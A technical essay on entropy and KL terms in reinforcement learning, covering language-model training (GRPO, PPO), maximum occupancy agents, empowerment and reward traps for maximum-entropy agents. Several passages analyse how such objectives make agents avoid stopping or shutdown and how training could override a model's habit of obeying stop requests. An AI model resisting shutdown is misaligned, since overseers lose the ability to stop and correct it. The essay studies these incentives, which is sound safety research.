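For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 entries. If a training method treats the whole response as one action, nothing follows that action, so there is no future value to consider. Most reinforcement learning on language models works token by token, so the effect of an entropy or KL term depends on whether the programmer puts it in the reward or the loss. A term in the reward adds up over the rest of the response and affects the value of earlier tokens, while a term in the loss, the quantity that the update directly minimizes, can act on each token separately.

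The older practice puts the KL term in the reward, which gives the KL-regularized objective described above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this traditional for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm long associated with training on human feedback, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it that way. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) proves that the Q-values then obey a Bellman recursion, so a token's value includes the KL penalties of the tokens that follow.

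Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now widely used to train models on problems with checkable answers, usually handles the term differently. It samples several responses to each prompt, gives every token in a response the same credit according to how the response scored against the others, and subtracts a KL penalty for each token in the loss. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove that this leaves out part of the gradient. In the full version, the update for token i includes

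−alpha · Σ_{j≥i} log( pi(a_j|s_j) / pi_0(a_j|s_j) )

The sum includes the current token and all later ones, because an early token affects what text follows and how far that text departs from the reference. The usual penalty covers only the current token, which makes it the KL counterpart of one-step entropy regularization.

Yao and colleagues add the missing terms after computing the credit for each response, because putting the KL cost into the reward first would distort GRPO's comparison between responses. Their correction raised the share of mathematical problems that their main large model solved at least once in sixteen attempts. It also kept the model's entropy higher and its policy closer to the reference.

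The local version is still used. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives it as the standard GRPO update, and *ARES* (2025) defends it because a KL term in the reward makes GRPO's credit assignment noisier. But *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* describes GRPO, too, as putting the KL term in the reward, so an algorithm's name isn't enough to tell which objective a model was trained on.

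The reference policy can also change during training. According to *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the original GRPO used a fixed reference, such as the model before reinforcement learning, while some variants use the current policy. The penalty in the paper's own experiments applies to departures from the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. A reference that changes with the policy limits the size of each update but doesn't keep the model close to its original behavior.

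Entropy terms usually enter through the policy update. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) contrasts PPO, which has an entropy bonus in its update objective, with Soft Actor-Critic, which maximizes entropy over the whole future. *TRE* (2026) and *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) both describe the usual bonus for language models as a per-token term added to the training objective. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gets an equivalent effect by adjusting each token's credit using only the sampled token's probability. None of these token-level methods gives a token credit for leading to text where the model can be more random.

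Even this local bonus is hard to use. In one run in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, a coefficient of 0.005 made a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy explode by step 40, whereas 0.001 did not. *TRE* found that a mild bonus helped with short responses and hurt with long ones. Length may matter because each token adds another chance of an error. If the bonus moves 0.1% of the probability at each token onto tokens that ruin the answer, 63% of responses with 1,000 tokens will contain at least one such token.

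*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) also blames the enormous number of possible responses, very few of which are good. It proposes computing entropy only over a smaller set of reasonable tokens, which is another way of deciding which actions count. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and considers the role of the bonuses unclear.

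The local pattern has exceptions. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* describes adding an entropy bonus to the reward or to the credit as a common approach. A bonus added to the reward could accumulate over later tokens and become an entropy reward in the full sense. Future entropy can also be penalized. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) derives a rule from a KL-regularized objective in which the reward is the original model's log-probability for the text. The rule makes a token less likely if the text after it is likely to be hard to predict.

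The effects that could arise in a language model therefore depend on the placement.

| Term and placement | Affects the value of earlier tokens? | What could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the loss | No | More random tokens, but no reason to continue or to seek options |
| Entropy in the reward | Yes, if later bonuses add up | An option premium, including a gain from longer responses |
| KL in the loss | No | A pull towards the reference at each token |
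| KL in the reward | Yes | A preference for text from which the reference does well, with no bonus for more actions |

Habits can pass from the reference to the trained model in every row, because training usually starts from the reference model and reinforces what it already does. A KL term with a fixed reference strengthens this effect, but it protects some habits better than others. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* separates long passages of generated text from the single decisions between them. The KL penalty for a passage grows with its length, while a decision incurs a penalty only once. Raising the probability of one decision from 1% to 99% adds a penalty of about 4.5 alpha. Departing from the reference by a divergence of only 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens adds 10 alpha. If a model's choice to obey or ignore a stop request depends on one token, a modest task reward could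 override the reference's habit.

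## How do agents that maximize only entropy behave, and how do they differ from empowerment maximizers?

If every other reward is zero, an agent with an entropy reward maximizes only entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (circulated in 2022, published in a journal in 2024) propose this as a theory of natural behaviour. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an animal eats to keep moving, and it moves to take as many different paths through the world as it can.

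The objective has two parts:

V_pi(s) = E[ Σ_t gamma^t ( alpha · H(A|s_t) + w · H(S'|s_t, a_t) ) ]

H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. H(S'|s,a) is the state entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has chosen its action. The weight on the state entropy is w. In a deterministic world the state entropy is zero, so w has no effect. If w is zero, the formula is the usual maximum entropy objective with the rewards removed, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge.

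The best policy again follows from a soft Bellman equation:

V(s) = alpha · log Σ_a exp( ( w · H(S'|s,a) + gamma · E[V(s')] ) / alpha )

If w is positive, the agent values random outcomes. When w equals alpha, a single action that leads to one of eight equally likely places is worth alpha · log 8, the same as a free choice among the eight.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy in which the gain from a transition depends smoothly on its probability, rarer transitions bring larger gains, and the occupancy of a two-step path is the sum of the occupancies of its steps. Probabilities multiply along a path while gains have to add, so the gain must be proportional to −log p. The proof uses the joint probability of an action and the state that follows, which gives action entropy and state entropy equal weight. Unequal weights are the designer's choice,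 and most of the paper's experiments set alpha to 1 and w to 0.

### Agents with nothing to gain but entropy

The first experiment used a grid of four connected rooms with food in a corner of each. An agent had up to nine actions: moving to any neighbouring square or staying where it was. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent that ran out of energy died and could then only do nothing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the occupancy agent with a random walker and a survival-rewarded agent, which received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive and a tiny bonus for reaching food. To make the survival-rewarded agent less predictable, they had it act at random 45% of the time, the level at which it still lived as long as the occupancy agent.

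The random walker starved before exploring much of the grid, and the agent rewarded for survival spent most of its time around one food source. The occupancy agent stored energy and roamed through all four rooms, eventually visiting every square unless the food gave too little energy. A larger energy store let it go longer between meals.

When its energy was low, the occupancy agent walked to the food with little or no variation, because it would lose all its future entropy by starving. Suppose, for illustration, that one of its nine actions leads to food, the other eight lead to starvation, and staying alive has a discounted value of 100 alpha. This is a modest figure, since nine free actions at every step would have a value of about 220 alpha with the paper's gamma of 0.99. The agent then takes a fatal action with a probability of about 8 · exp(−100), or 3 in 10⁴³. The temperature makes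 no difference, as in the shutdown example. An agent that maximizes only entropy can therefore be extremely reliable at staying alive.

In the second experiment, a mouse had to leave its home to reach the only food while a cat chased it. As the mouse, the occupancy agent often teased the cat and then ran around an obstacle, drawing the cat away from the food. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas the agent rewarded for survival made up to 90% of its circuits clockwise. A survival maximizer has no reason to vary its route, so if one direction is even slightly safer, it will take that direction whenever it isn't acting at random. Both directions are near-optimal for the occupancy agent, so it uses both. It also ran from the cat when it was well fed, but risked being caught to reach the food when it was starving.

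In the third experiment, each agent controlled a cart that balances a pole, and died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The agent rewarded for survival kept the pole nearly upright. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side across a wide range of angles, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. The agent rewarded for survival still used a much narrower range when the researchers added enough random actions to its behavior to match the two agents' lifetimes.

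They then trained a simulated four-legged robot with Soft Actor-Critic and a reward of zero everywhere. An episode ended if the robot's body dropped too low or rose too high. The robot learned to stand and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. A robot rewarded for surviving had a similar lifetime but spent long periods hardly moving. When they added food and a limited energy store, the occupancy robot went straight to the food and wandered only after eating.

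The robot's actions are continuous, so this result depends on the units used to measure them. If each motor's allowed range had been less than one unit wide, the entropy of the robot's actions would have been negative and the same objective would have rewarded falling over.

### Is it the objective or the kind of noise?

The agents rewarded for survival in these comparisons took random actions equally often in every state, including dangerous ones. An agent with a Boltzmann choice over hard survival values would act almost at random when it was safe, because its actions would have similar values. When it was starving, most actions would be much worse than the best one, so it would rarely take them. Some of the difference between the agents may therefore come from the kind of noise that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent rewarded for survival.

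A later experiment comes closer to the missing comparison. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't see everything. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners, and it can tell whether a source is full only by standing on it. It estimates the probability that each source is full and uses those estimates to plan. When it had more than about 15 of its 30 units of energy, it wandered between the two sources. Below that level, its policy became much more concentrated and it headed for food.

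They compared it with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents try to reach preferred states and avoid ambiguous observations. In this test, the agent preferred all states equally except death. One version chose actions with probabilities that rose exponentially with their value, but did not count its later randomness as a benefit. This has the form of one-step entropy regularization. That version also acted more randomly when it had plenty of energy, so an agent can adjust its randomness to the danger without an entropy reward.

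At the setting where the two agents were about equally random and lived for similar lengths of time, the occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. This suggests that valuing future entropy widens an agent's range even when its choices are no more random. But the gap may partly have another cause. By the paper's formula, standing on a food source halves the active inference agent's penalty for ambiguous observations, from 1.39 to 0.69 per step, which gives it a reason to stay near food.

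### Where the will to survive comes from

In every experiment where the agent can die, the programmer decided that a dead agent has only one action or a value of zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their framework "implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that this instinct depends on a constraint hidden in how the designer divides the system into actions and states.

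Suppose a dead agent in the four-room world could still choose among nine actions that did nothing. Its soft value would be alpha · log 9/(1 − gamma), the highest possible in that world. A living agent sometimes stands beside a wall, where it has fewer than nine moves, so being alive would have a slightly lower value than being dead, and the agent would have no reason to eat.

Physicists had a similar argument a decade earlier. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a system towards positions with more possible futures:

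F(x) = T · ∇S(x)

Here S(x) is the entropy of the paths the system might follow from position x over a fixed period, and T sets the strength of the force. Physics Today's *simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* reports that a simulated particle in a box moved to the centre, and that a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung up and stayed inverted. Behaviour in other simulations resembled tool use and cooperation. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the principle as giving every available future path the same probability. A maximum entropy agent does the same in a deterministic world without rewards or discounting.

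Kappen (2013), in *Comment: Causal entropic forces*, objected that the force vanishes if the random disturbances are the same everywhere. Each step then adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system starts, so the gradient of the total is zero. A maximum entropy agent is indifferent for the same reason when every state offers the same number of actions. Kappen suggested measuring the entropy relative to a reference process, which can restore a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer had not specified one. Without one, he wrote, the behaviour might come entirely from the system's interaction with the walls.

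Another critique, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), claimed that its authors had already published the main relations in a simpler model. Kappen's objection matters more here. It allows for interesting behaviour in a world with walls, but it means that this behaviour reflects the boundaries at least as much as the principle, as does the behaviour of the occupancy agents.

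### When unpredictability counts too

Giving state entropy a positive weight attracts an agent to noise. In one version of the four-room world, any move inside one of the rooms sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a larger weight spent more time in that room. Agents that looked further ahead spent less time there, because they could not reliably reach food from inside it.

The balancing cart had a similar choice when its controls sometimes failed on the right half of the track. With w at 0, the agent avoided that half more as failures became more common. With w at 1, it spent the most time there at an intermediate failure rate. Depending on the weight and the failure rate, preferring that half could shorten its life considerably. Rewarding state entropy can therefore reduce survival, whereas an agent rewarded only for the entropy of its actions avoids noise that might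 kill it.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use state entropy to model a simple form of altruism. An agent shares a small arena with a pet that moves at random. A fence that never blocks the agent confines the pet unless the agent opens it with a lever. When w was 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, since using the lever was just another action. When w was 1, the fence was open nearly all the time.

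The state includes the pet's position, so a free pet makes the next state less predictable. By the rules of the arena, a free pet in the middle has nine equally likely moves, with an entropy of 2.20, and a confined pet has at most six, with an entropy of 1.79. The agent gives up some use of the lever to gain this extra entropy.

The word "altruism" overstates this behavior, because the objective rewards the pet's unpredictability and gives no weight to whether the pet can get what it wants. If the pet always walked straight to its bowl, its movements would add no state entropy, and the agent would gain nothing directly from opening the fence.

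### Empowerment counts places rather than paths

Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, in *Empowerment: A universal agent-centric measure of control*. For a horizon of n steps, it is

C_n(s) = max over p of I( A_1...A_n ; S_n | s )

where p is a probability distribution over sequences of n actions and S_n is the state at the end. I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state:

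I = H(S_n | s) − H(S_n | s, A_1...A_n)

The first term is large if the agent can reach many different states, and the second is small if its actions determine which one it reaches. Kiefer describes these properties as variety and controllability. Engineers call the maximum the channel capacity, because the agent's actions are like a message and the resulting state is like the signal received.

In a deterministic world the second term is zero. The agent does best by making every reachable state equally likely, so its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach in n steps. The soft value of an entropy-only agent, by contrast, counts paths, and many paths can end in the same state.

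Suppose an agent on a large grid can move up, down, left or right or stay where it is, and moving into a wall leaves it in place. It has 25 possible two-step action sequences from any square. These lead to 13 different squares from the middle of the grid and six from a corner. The two-step empowerment is therefore log 13, or 2.56, in the middle and log 6, or 1.79, in the corner. The maximum entropy of the action sequences is log 25, or 3.22, in both places, so an entropy-only agent has no preference between them.

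The gap widens as the horizon gets longer. After ten steps in open space, there are nearly ten million possible action sequences, but they lead to only 221 squares. Path entropy grows by the same amount with every step, while empowerment grows slowly.

### Three rooms

Choice, luck and control are easiest to tell apart over a single step. Suppose one room has ten buttons that do nothing, a second has four exits, each to a different place, and a third has one door that leads to one of sixteen places with equal probability. The table gives the largest value of each measure in each room, using natural logarithms and ignoring everything after that step. Transition entropy, unlike state entropy, is calculated without knowing the action.

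| Room | Action entropy | Transition entropy | State entropy | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten buttons without effect | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four real exits | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Random door to sixteen places | 0 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for action entropy prefers the useless buttons, and one rewarded for transition entropy prefers the random door. An occupancy agent with equal weights, which adds the action and state entropies, also prefers the random door and ranks the room with real exits last. Only an empowerment maximizer ranks the real exits first, because empowerment here equals transition entropy minus state entropy, so random outcomes and duplicate actions don't increase it.

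Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that a negative w would make their objective approximate empowerment by penalizing unpredictable outcomes. With alpha at 1 and w at −1, the three rooms would score 2.30, 1.39 and −2.77. The random door is no longer attractive, but the room with the useless buttons still scores highest. The approximation works only if different actions have recognizably different results.

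Like transition entropy, empowerment also depends on which states the designer counts as different.

### How empowerment maximizers behave

Empowerment gives each state a score, but a designer still has to decide how the agent should use it. *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) stresses that the action sequences in the definition are only potential ones. In the usual greedy form, the agent moves to the state with the highest empowerment among those it can reach next.

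Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this greedy form in the four-room world with a horizon of five steps. The agent preferred the middle of a room, from which it could reach the most squares, and went to the food when its energy was low. It rarely went elsewhere. With the cart and pole, the empowerment maximizer kept the pole close to upright. A balanced pole can fall either way after a small push, so the agent's next few actions make a large difference. The agent had to keep correcting the pole's balance, but its path was predictable and resembled that of the agent rewarded for surviving.

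*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent that maximizes empowerment may stay in a fairly small area as long as it can switch among many states there. It can therefore keep its options open without using most of them, whereas an entropy-only agent uses its options because it is rewarded for choosing at random.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues favour their own principle, and the design of their comparison favours it too. They measured success largely by how varied the behaviour was, which is what their agent maximizes. Their occupancy agent also planned over an unlimited discounted future, while the empowerment maximizer compared five-step scores and always took the highest-scoring move, except in ties. A designer could add noise to that choice or plan for empowerment over a longer period, so the results are good evidence about greedy, short-sighted empowerment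 but weaker evidence about empowerment as a goal.

The same limitation affects the 2026 comparison. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also found that an empowerment maximizer stayed near one food source, but they used a horizon of five steps, and the two sources were eight steps apart. They say that a ten-step horizon would have required too much computation. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences per state for a horizon of five steps and almost ten million for ten.

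Neither kind of agent is necessarily curious. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, an agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a display, and playing with the display, which means never finding out. An agent that maximizes its empowerment over time always plays, because it can use buttons to control a digit on the display. In a separate example with an unknown fact, a maximum occupancy agent following any of its best policies looks up the fact only a third of the time. Both agents value what they can do in the world as they understand it, rather than learning which option will turn out best.

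### Newer forms of empowerment and a combined objective

In the original definition of empowerment, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, so the measure can miss control that depends on reacting to events. Suppose a coin is tossed, the agent sees the result, and a lamp lights only if the agent then presses the matching button. If the agent had to choose a button before the toss, the lamp would light half the time whatever it chose, so the agent's influence over the lamp would be zero. An agent that can react decides whether the lamp lights, so its influence is log 2. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) studies this closed-loop empowerment, in which the agent chooses among policies that respond to what happens. It also distinguishes potential empowerment, the most influence an agent could have, from effective empowerment, the influence it has when it acts in a particular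 way.

Mutual information has a new problem when an agent reacts to events. In an example from Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, chance puts an agent in one of two states, and its next action depends on which. The action then carries information about where the agent landed, which the agent didn't influence. Mutual information over the whole path includes this information, so it exceeds the sum of the separate steps by log 2. This is why they say that empowerment can't be written as a reward collected step by step. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead uses directed information, which counts only the influence of actions on later states and removes the extra log 2 in this example.

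Felix Leibfried, Sergio Pascual-Díaz and Jordi Grau-Moya had already found a way to combine one-step influence with reward, in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019). In the notation used here, their equation is

V(s) = max over pi of Σ_a pi(a|s) · ( r(s,a) + E[ alpha · log( q(a|s,s') / pi(a|s) ) + gamma · V(s') ] )

where q(a|s,s') is again the probability of the action given the states before and after. The logarithm is the same term that Baram and colleagues later used to discount duplicate actions. If every action leads to a different state, q is 1 and the equation becomes the soft Bellman equation. Leibfried and his co-authors reported faster early learning on simulated robots, and final performance that was competitive with other methods.

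This objective sums the influence the agent actually has at each step, so it differs from the n-step capacity that Klyubin and his co-authors defined. But it shows how shutdown avoidance changes when duplicate actions stop counting. In the example with nine ways to continue and one way to stop, the entropy reward made the chance of stopping about 10⁻⁹⁵ per step. Under the combined equation with no reward, the nine actions count as one because they all lead back to the same state, and the agent stops about 3% of the time. If the nine actions led to nine different states with the same choices in each, the probability would fall back to about 10⁻⁹⁵.

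A greedy empowerment maximizer would never stop in either case. While the process runs, the agent can choose whether to continue, so its one-step empowerment is at least log 2, and this falls to zero once the process stops.

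## When does the agent give up reward to keep more actions acceptable?

An agent with an entropy reward may seek out states where its actions make no difference, which an empowerment maximizer avoids. This is because an action counts as near-optimal if it is almost as good as the best action in the same state. If every action in a state leads to the same bad result, they all count fully as near-optimal.

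### A certain loss against a narrow target

Zhang and colleagues built a small problem in which this preference makes the agent lose reward. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1, then picks another, and the episode ends. If the first number is negative, the agent enters a demanding state, where a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other number gives −20. Otherwise, it enters a forgiving state, where every number gives −1.

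A reward maximizer enters the demanding state and hits the target, which covers a tenth of the range. With alpha at 1 and gamma at 0.99, the soft values are

V(demanding) = log( 0.2 · e^0.99 + 1.8 · e^−19.8 ) ≈ −0.62

V(forgiving) = log( 2 · e^−0.99 ) ≈ −0.30

where 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the ranges that lead to each result. So the agent prefers the certain loss. (Zhang and colleagues discount slightly differently and get −0.603 and −0.304 for the two options at the first choice.)

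The forgiving state has ten times as wide a range of acceptable actions, which gives it an advantage of log 10, or about 2.30, when the temperature alpha is 1. This exceeds the discounted difference in reward, 1.98, so the agent prefers the forgiving state. At other temperatures the advantage is alpha · log 10, so the agent prefers the state with the higher reward when alpha falls below about 0.86.

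The penalty of 20 matters because it makes nine tenths of the range unacceptable. The agent isn't avoiding the risk of losing 20, since in the demanding state it would miss the target only about once in 120 million tries. Any penalty above about 2.2 would produce the same preference.

| alpha | Chance of choosing the certain loss, entropy reward | Chance of choosing it, Boltzmann choice over hard values |
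|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.006% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.86 | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 79% | 27% |

Lowering the temperature reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At an alpha of 0.1, the agent would still prefer the forgiving state if that state's reward were anywhere between about 0.77 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on the problem. Soft Actor-Critic centered its actions on the middle of the range that leads to the certain loss, while PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go for the target. They report that almost all of Soft Actor-Critic's attempts ended in the certain loss, compared with 58% under the exact solution. One reason for the difference is that the algorithm uses a bell-shaped distribution, which can't spread evenly over a narrow target and so has even less entropy there. In their calculation, this widened the gap between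 the two options from about 0.3 to about 1.2.

A KL penalty towards a uniform policy doesn't change the agent's preference for the forgiving state. Both soft values fall by log 2, to −1.31 for the demanding state and −0.99 for the forgiving one. The KL term removes the bonus for a large action set, but the agent still has to depart from the reference policy to hit the target, which incurs a penalty of 2.30. In the forgiving state, it can follow the reference policy without penalty. If the reference policy hit the target more than about 14% of the time, the agent would prefer the demanding state.

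### Traps that a designer can add to any problem

Zhang and colleagues prove that such traps can be added to any decision problem with continuous actions. The designer picks a state where the agent is to go wrong and inserts an extra state before each of its possible next states. In each extra state, one part of the action range leads to the original next state, and another part leads to a dead end that gives a fixed reward. The designer sets the widths of the two parts and the reward at the dead end.

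These settings can give the extra state any soft value. The agent's policy at the chosen state depends on the soft values of the states that follow, so the designer can turn that policy into any distribution over actions without changing behaviour in the other original states. Continuing from the extra state gives a reward of (1 − gamma) times the next state's value, which makes up for the delay, so a reward maximizer behaves as before. By adding traps everywhere, the designer can produce a problem in which the maximum entropy agent earns as little as the worst policy in the original problem, while the best policy earns as much as it did before.

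The theorem shows that the bad policy is the exact solution to the agent's objective, so too little training or exploration can't explain it. It doesn't show how often traps occur in problems that weren't designed to contain them. A trap that leaves the reward maximizer unaffected can't yield more reward than continuing does, so it has to attract the maximum entropy agent through the width of its action range. At a temperature of 0.2, that range must be about 72 billion times as wide to overcome a difference of 5 in reward. The theorem lets the designer make the ranges as wide as necessary, but a robot's motors have fixed limits.

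Ratios this large are more plausible than they look, because they multiply across action dimensions and time steps. If a drone has to set each of its four rotors within the correct tenth of its range, only one combination in 10,000 is acceptable. Over ten such steps, only one sequence in 10⁴⁰ is acceptable.

### How much reward the agent can lose

For a finite set of actions A, there is a general limit on the loss. Write J(pi) for a policy's expected discounted reward and H_total(pi) for its expected discounted entropy. The maximum entropy policy, pi_alpha, has the highest possible J + alpha · H_total, so it scores at least as well on that sum as the reward-optimal policy, pi*. Rearranging gives

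J(pi*) − J(pi_alpha) ≤ alpha · ( H_total(pi_alpha) − H_total(pi*) ) ≤ alpha · log |A| / (1 − gamma)

The last step holds because the entropy here is between 0 and log |A| at every time step. This is the bound that Pitis states.

An agent can lose nearly this much reward. In the example with nine ways to continue and one way to stop, the bound is 23.0 when the temperature alpha is 0.1 and gamma is 0.99. If stopping gives a reward of 20, the agent stops about three times in a billion steps, so it gives up practically all of the 20. Halving alpha to 0.05 raises the probability of stopping at each step to 84%, and the loss falls to about 0.04.

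Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, explain why the loss can fall so abruptly. They prove that for agents with a KL penalty in finite problems, the loss eventually shrinks in proportion to exp(−Delta/alpha), apart from a factor that changes more slowly. Delta is the smallest amount by which any inferior action falls short of the best one in its state, measured in hard values. They also prove a matching lower bound, so this rate can't be improved in general. In practice, a designer rarely knows Delta, and a single close decision anywhere in the problem makes it small.

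Pitis also proves that the agent's true return, meaning its expected reward without the entropy term, never rises as the temperature rises. Compare the best policies at a lower temperature alpha_1 and a higher one alpha_2, and write J_1, H_1, J_2 and H_2 for their total rewards and entropies. Each policy is the best one at its own temperature, so

J_1 + alpha_1 · H_1 ≥ J_2 + alpha_1 · H_2

J_2 + alpha_2 · H_2 ≥ J_1 + alpha_2 · H_1

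Adding the two lines shows that H_2 is at least H_1. The first line then implies that J_1 exceeds J_2 by at least alpha_1 · (H_2 − H_1), which can't be negative. So once the agent has solved its problem exactly, extra entropy never comes with extra reward. During training it may, because acting more randomly can help the agent discover things it would otherwise miss.

Both results assume a discount factor below 1. Pitis gives an example where some actions make the future count for more. A safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the weight of everything after it, while a risky action gives a reward of −25 and doubles that weight. A reward maximizer always plays safe and gets a weighted total of 20. Above a temperature of about 2.6, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution, because the agent takes the risky action often enough for its soft value to grow without limit.

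For language models, the corresponding limit on the loss is very large. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* derives this limit for training that rewards the entropy of the whole response. Apart from a term for incomplete training, the limit equals alpha times the logarithm of the ratio of possible responses to optimal ones. The log 10 in the target problem has the same form, since one action in ten was acceptable there. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 tokens and a single optimal answer, the limit is about 11,500 alpha. A million optimal answers would lower it by only about 14 alpha.

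A bound of this kind gives a worst case, so the paper also reports a test on an artificial problem with 100,000 actions. The entropy bonus improved performance when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but did not help when five or fewer were.

### Vehicles, drones and walking robots

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the same effect in simulated control tasks, with five random seeds for each algorithm. Soft Actor-Critic did worse than PPO on three of them:

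- steering a fast vehicle along a curved track;
- flying a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, along a straight path;
- controlling the eight joints of a small four-legged robot.

Soft Actor-Critic quickly learned to fly a simplified quadrotor in which it controlled only thrust and pitch. When it had to set all four rotor speeds, it always failed, while PPO still succeeded.

The two algorithms differ in more than their treatment of entropy, so comparing them isn't enough to identify the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a second set of Q-values, without entropy, on the data Soft Actor-Critic had collected. They examined a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track. The Q-values without entropy were highest for a small region of actions that would steer it back while braking, which is also what PPO did, whereas those with entropy were highest for driving on, away from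 the track, because the policy was more random in the states that followed. In the quadrotor task, the entropy term similarly hid the need for more thrust.

They also tested SAC-AdaEnt, a version of the algorithm that compares the two sets of values in each state and updates the policy with the plain values where the two sets differ greatly. In those states, it becomes a form of one-step entropy regularization. The table gives average total reward, with standard deviations. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a standard task on which Soft Actor-Critic did well.

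| Algorithm | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic, alpha = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Automatic temperature adjustment helped with the vehicle and hurt with the quadrotor, and it still scored below PPO on the hard tasks. It changes alpha for every state, so it can't make the agent precise only where precision matters. SAC-AdaEnt can do this, and it had the best average on both hard tasks. The vehicle evidence is weak because there were only five seeds and the scores varied widely, but the quadrotor result is clearer. The change SAC-AdaEnt makes to SAC also improved soft Q-learning, another maximum entropy algorithm, from −2,715 to −2,078 on the vehicle and from −6,082 to −4,500 on the quadrotor.

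Zhang and colleagues don't propose SAC-AdaEnt for general use, because comparing the two sets of values becomes impractical in larger problems. A simpler alternative is to leave entropy out of the values in every state, as Yu and colleagues did. Comparing SAC-AdaEnt with this alternative would show whether the agent gains anything by keeping the entropy reward in less critical states.

The same distortion helped on three other tasks. In one, a wall blocked the agent's direct path to its goal. PPO went up to the wall and got stuck there, because each step towards the goal brought an immediate reward. Soft Actor-Critic learned to go around it. Soft Actor-Critic also did better than PPO on Hopper, where the entropy term encouraged a risky forward lean that looked worse at that stage of training but led to faster hopping later.

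Results on standard tasks vary too. In *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Soft Actor-Critic beat PPO by 9,336 to 6,869 on a simulated humanoid and by 6,201 to 4,832 on a two-legged walker, but scored slightly lower on Hopper. The paper proposes a different remedy for the single temperature. Its algorithm learns separate values for reward and future entropy, and sets a target for the entropy of the whole path, so the agent can be precise in some states and random in others. The algorithm scored 12,542 on the humanoid, compared with 10,829 for the one it extends. The researchers had to set a much lower entropy target than usual for the humanoid and the walker, because these robots easily fall over when they act too randomly.

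The new target gives their agent more freedom over where to act randomly. But the agent still counts future entropy when it chooses actions, so it still has a reason to seek states where many actions are acceptable.

### Precision once and precision at every step

The longer an agent has to act precisely, the more entropy reward it gives up. Suppose a vehicle can stay on its track only by choosing from the best tenth of its actions at every step, while off the track all actions are equally bad. With alpha at 0.2, the vehicle earns 0.46 more entropy reward per step off the track. With gamma at 0.99, this adds up to 46 over an unlimited future, so the agent will prefer the track only if staying on it earns at least 46 more in discounted reward.

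Needing a single precise action lowers the soft value much less. If only one action in a billion gets the agent through a gate, passing through it lowers the soft value by about 20.7 alpha. If the agent then has ten equally good actions at every step forever, the entropy of those choices adds about 230 alpha. An agent choosing between the gate and an immediate end will almost always go through the gate, just as the starving occupancy agent walked straight to its food.

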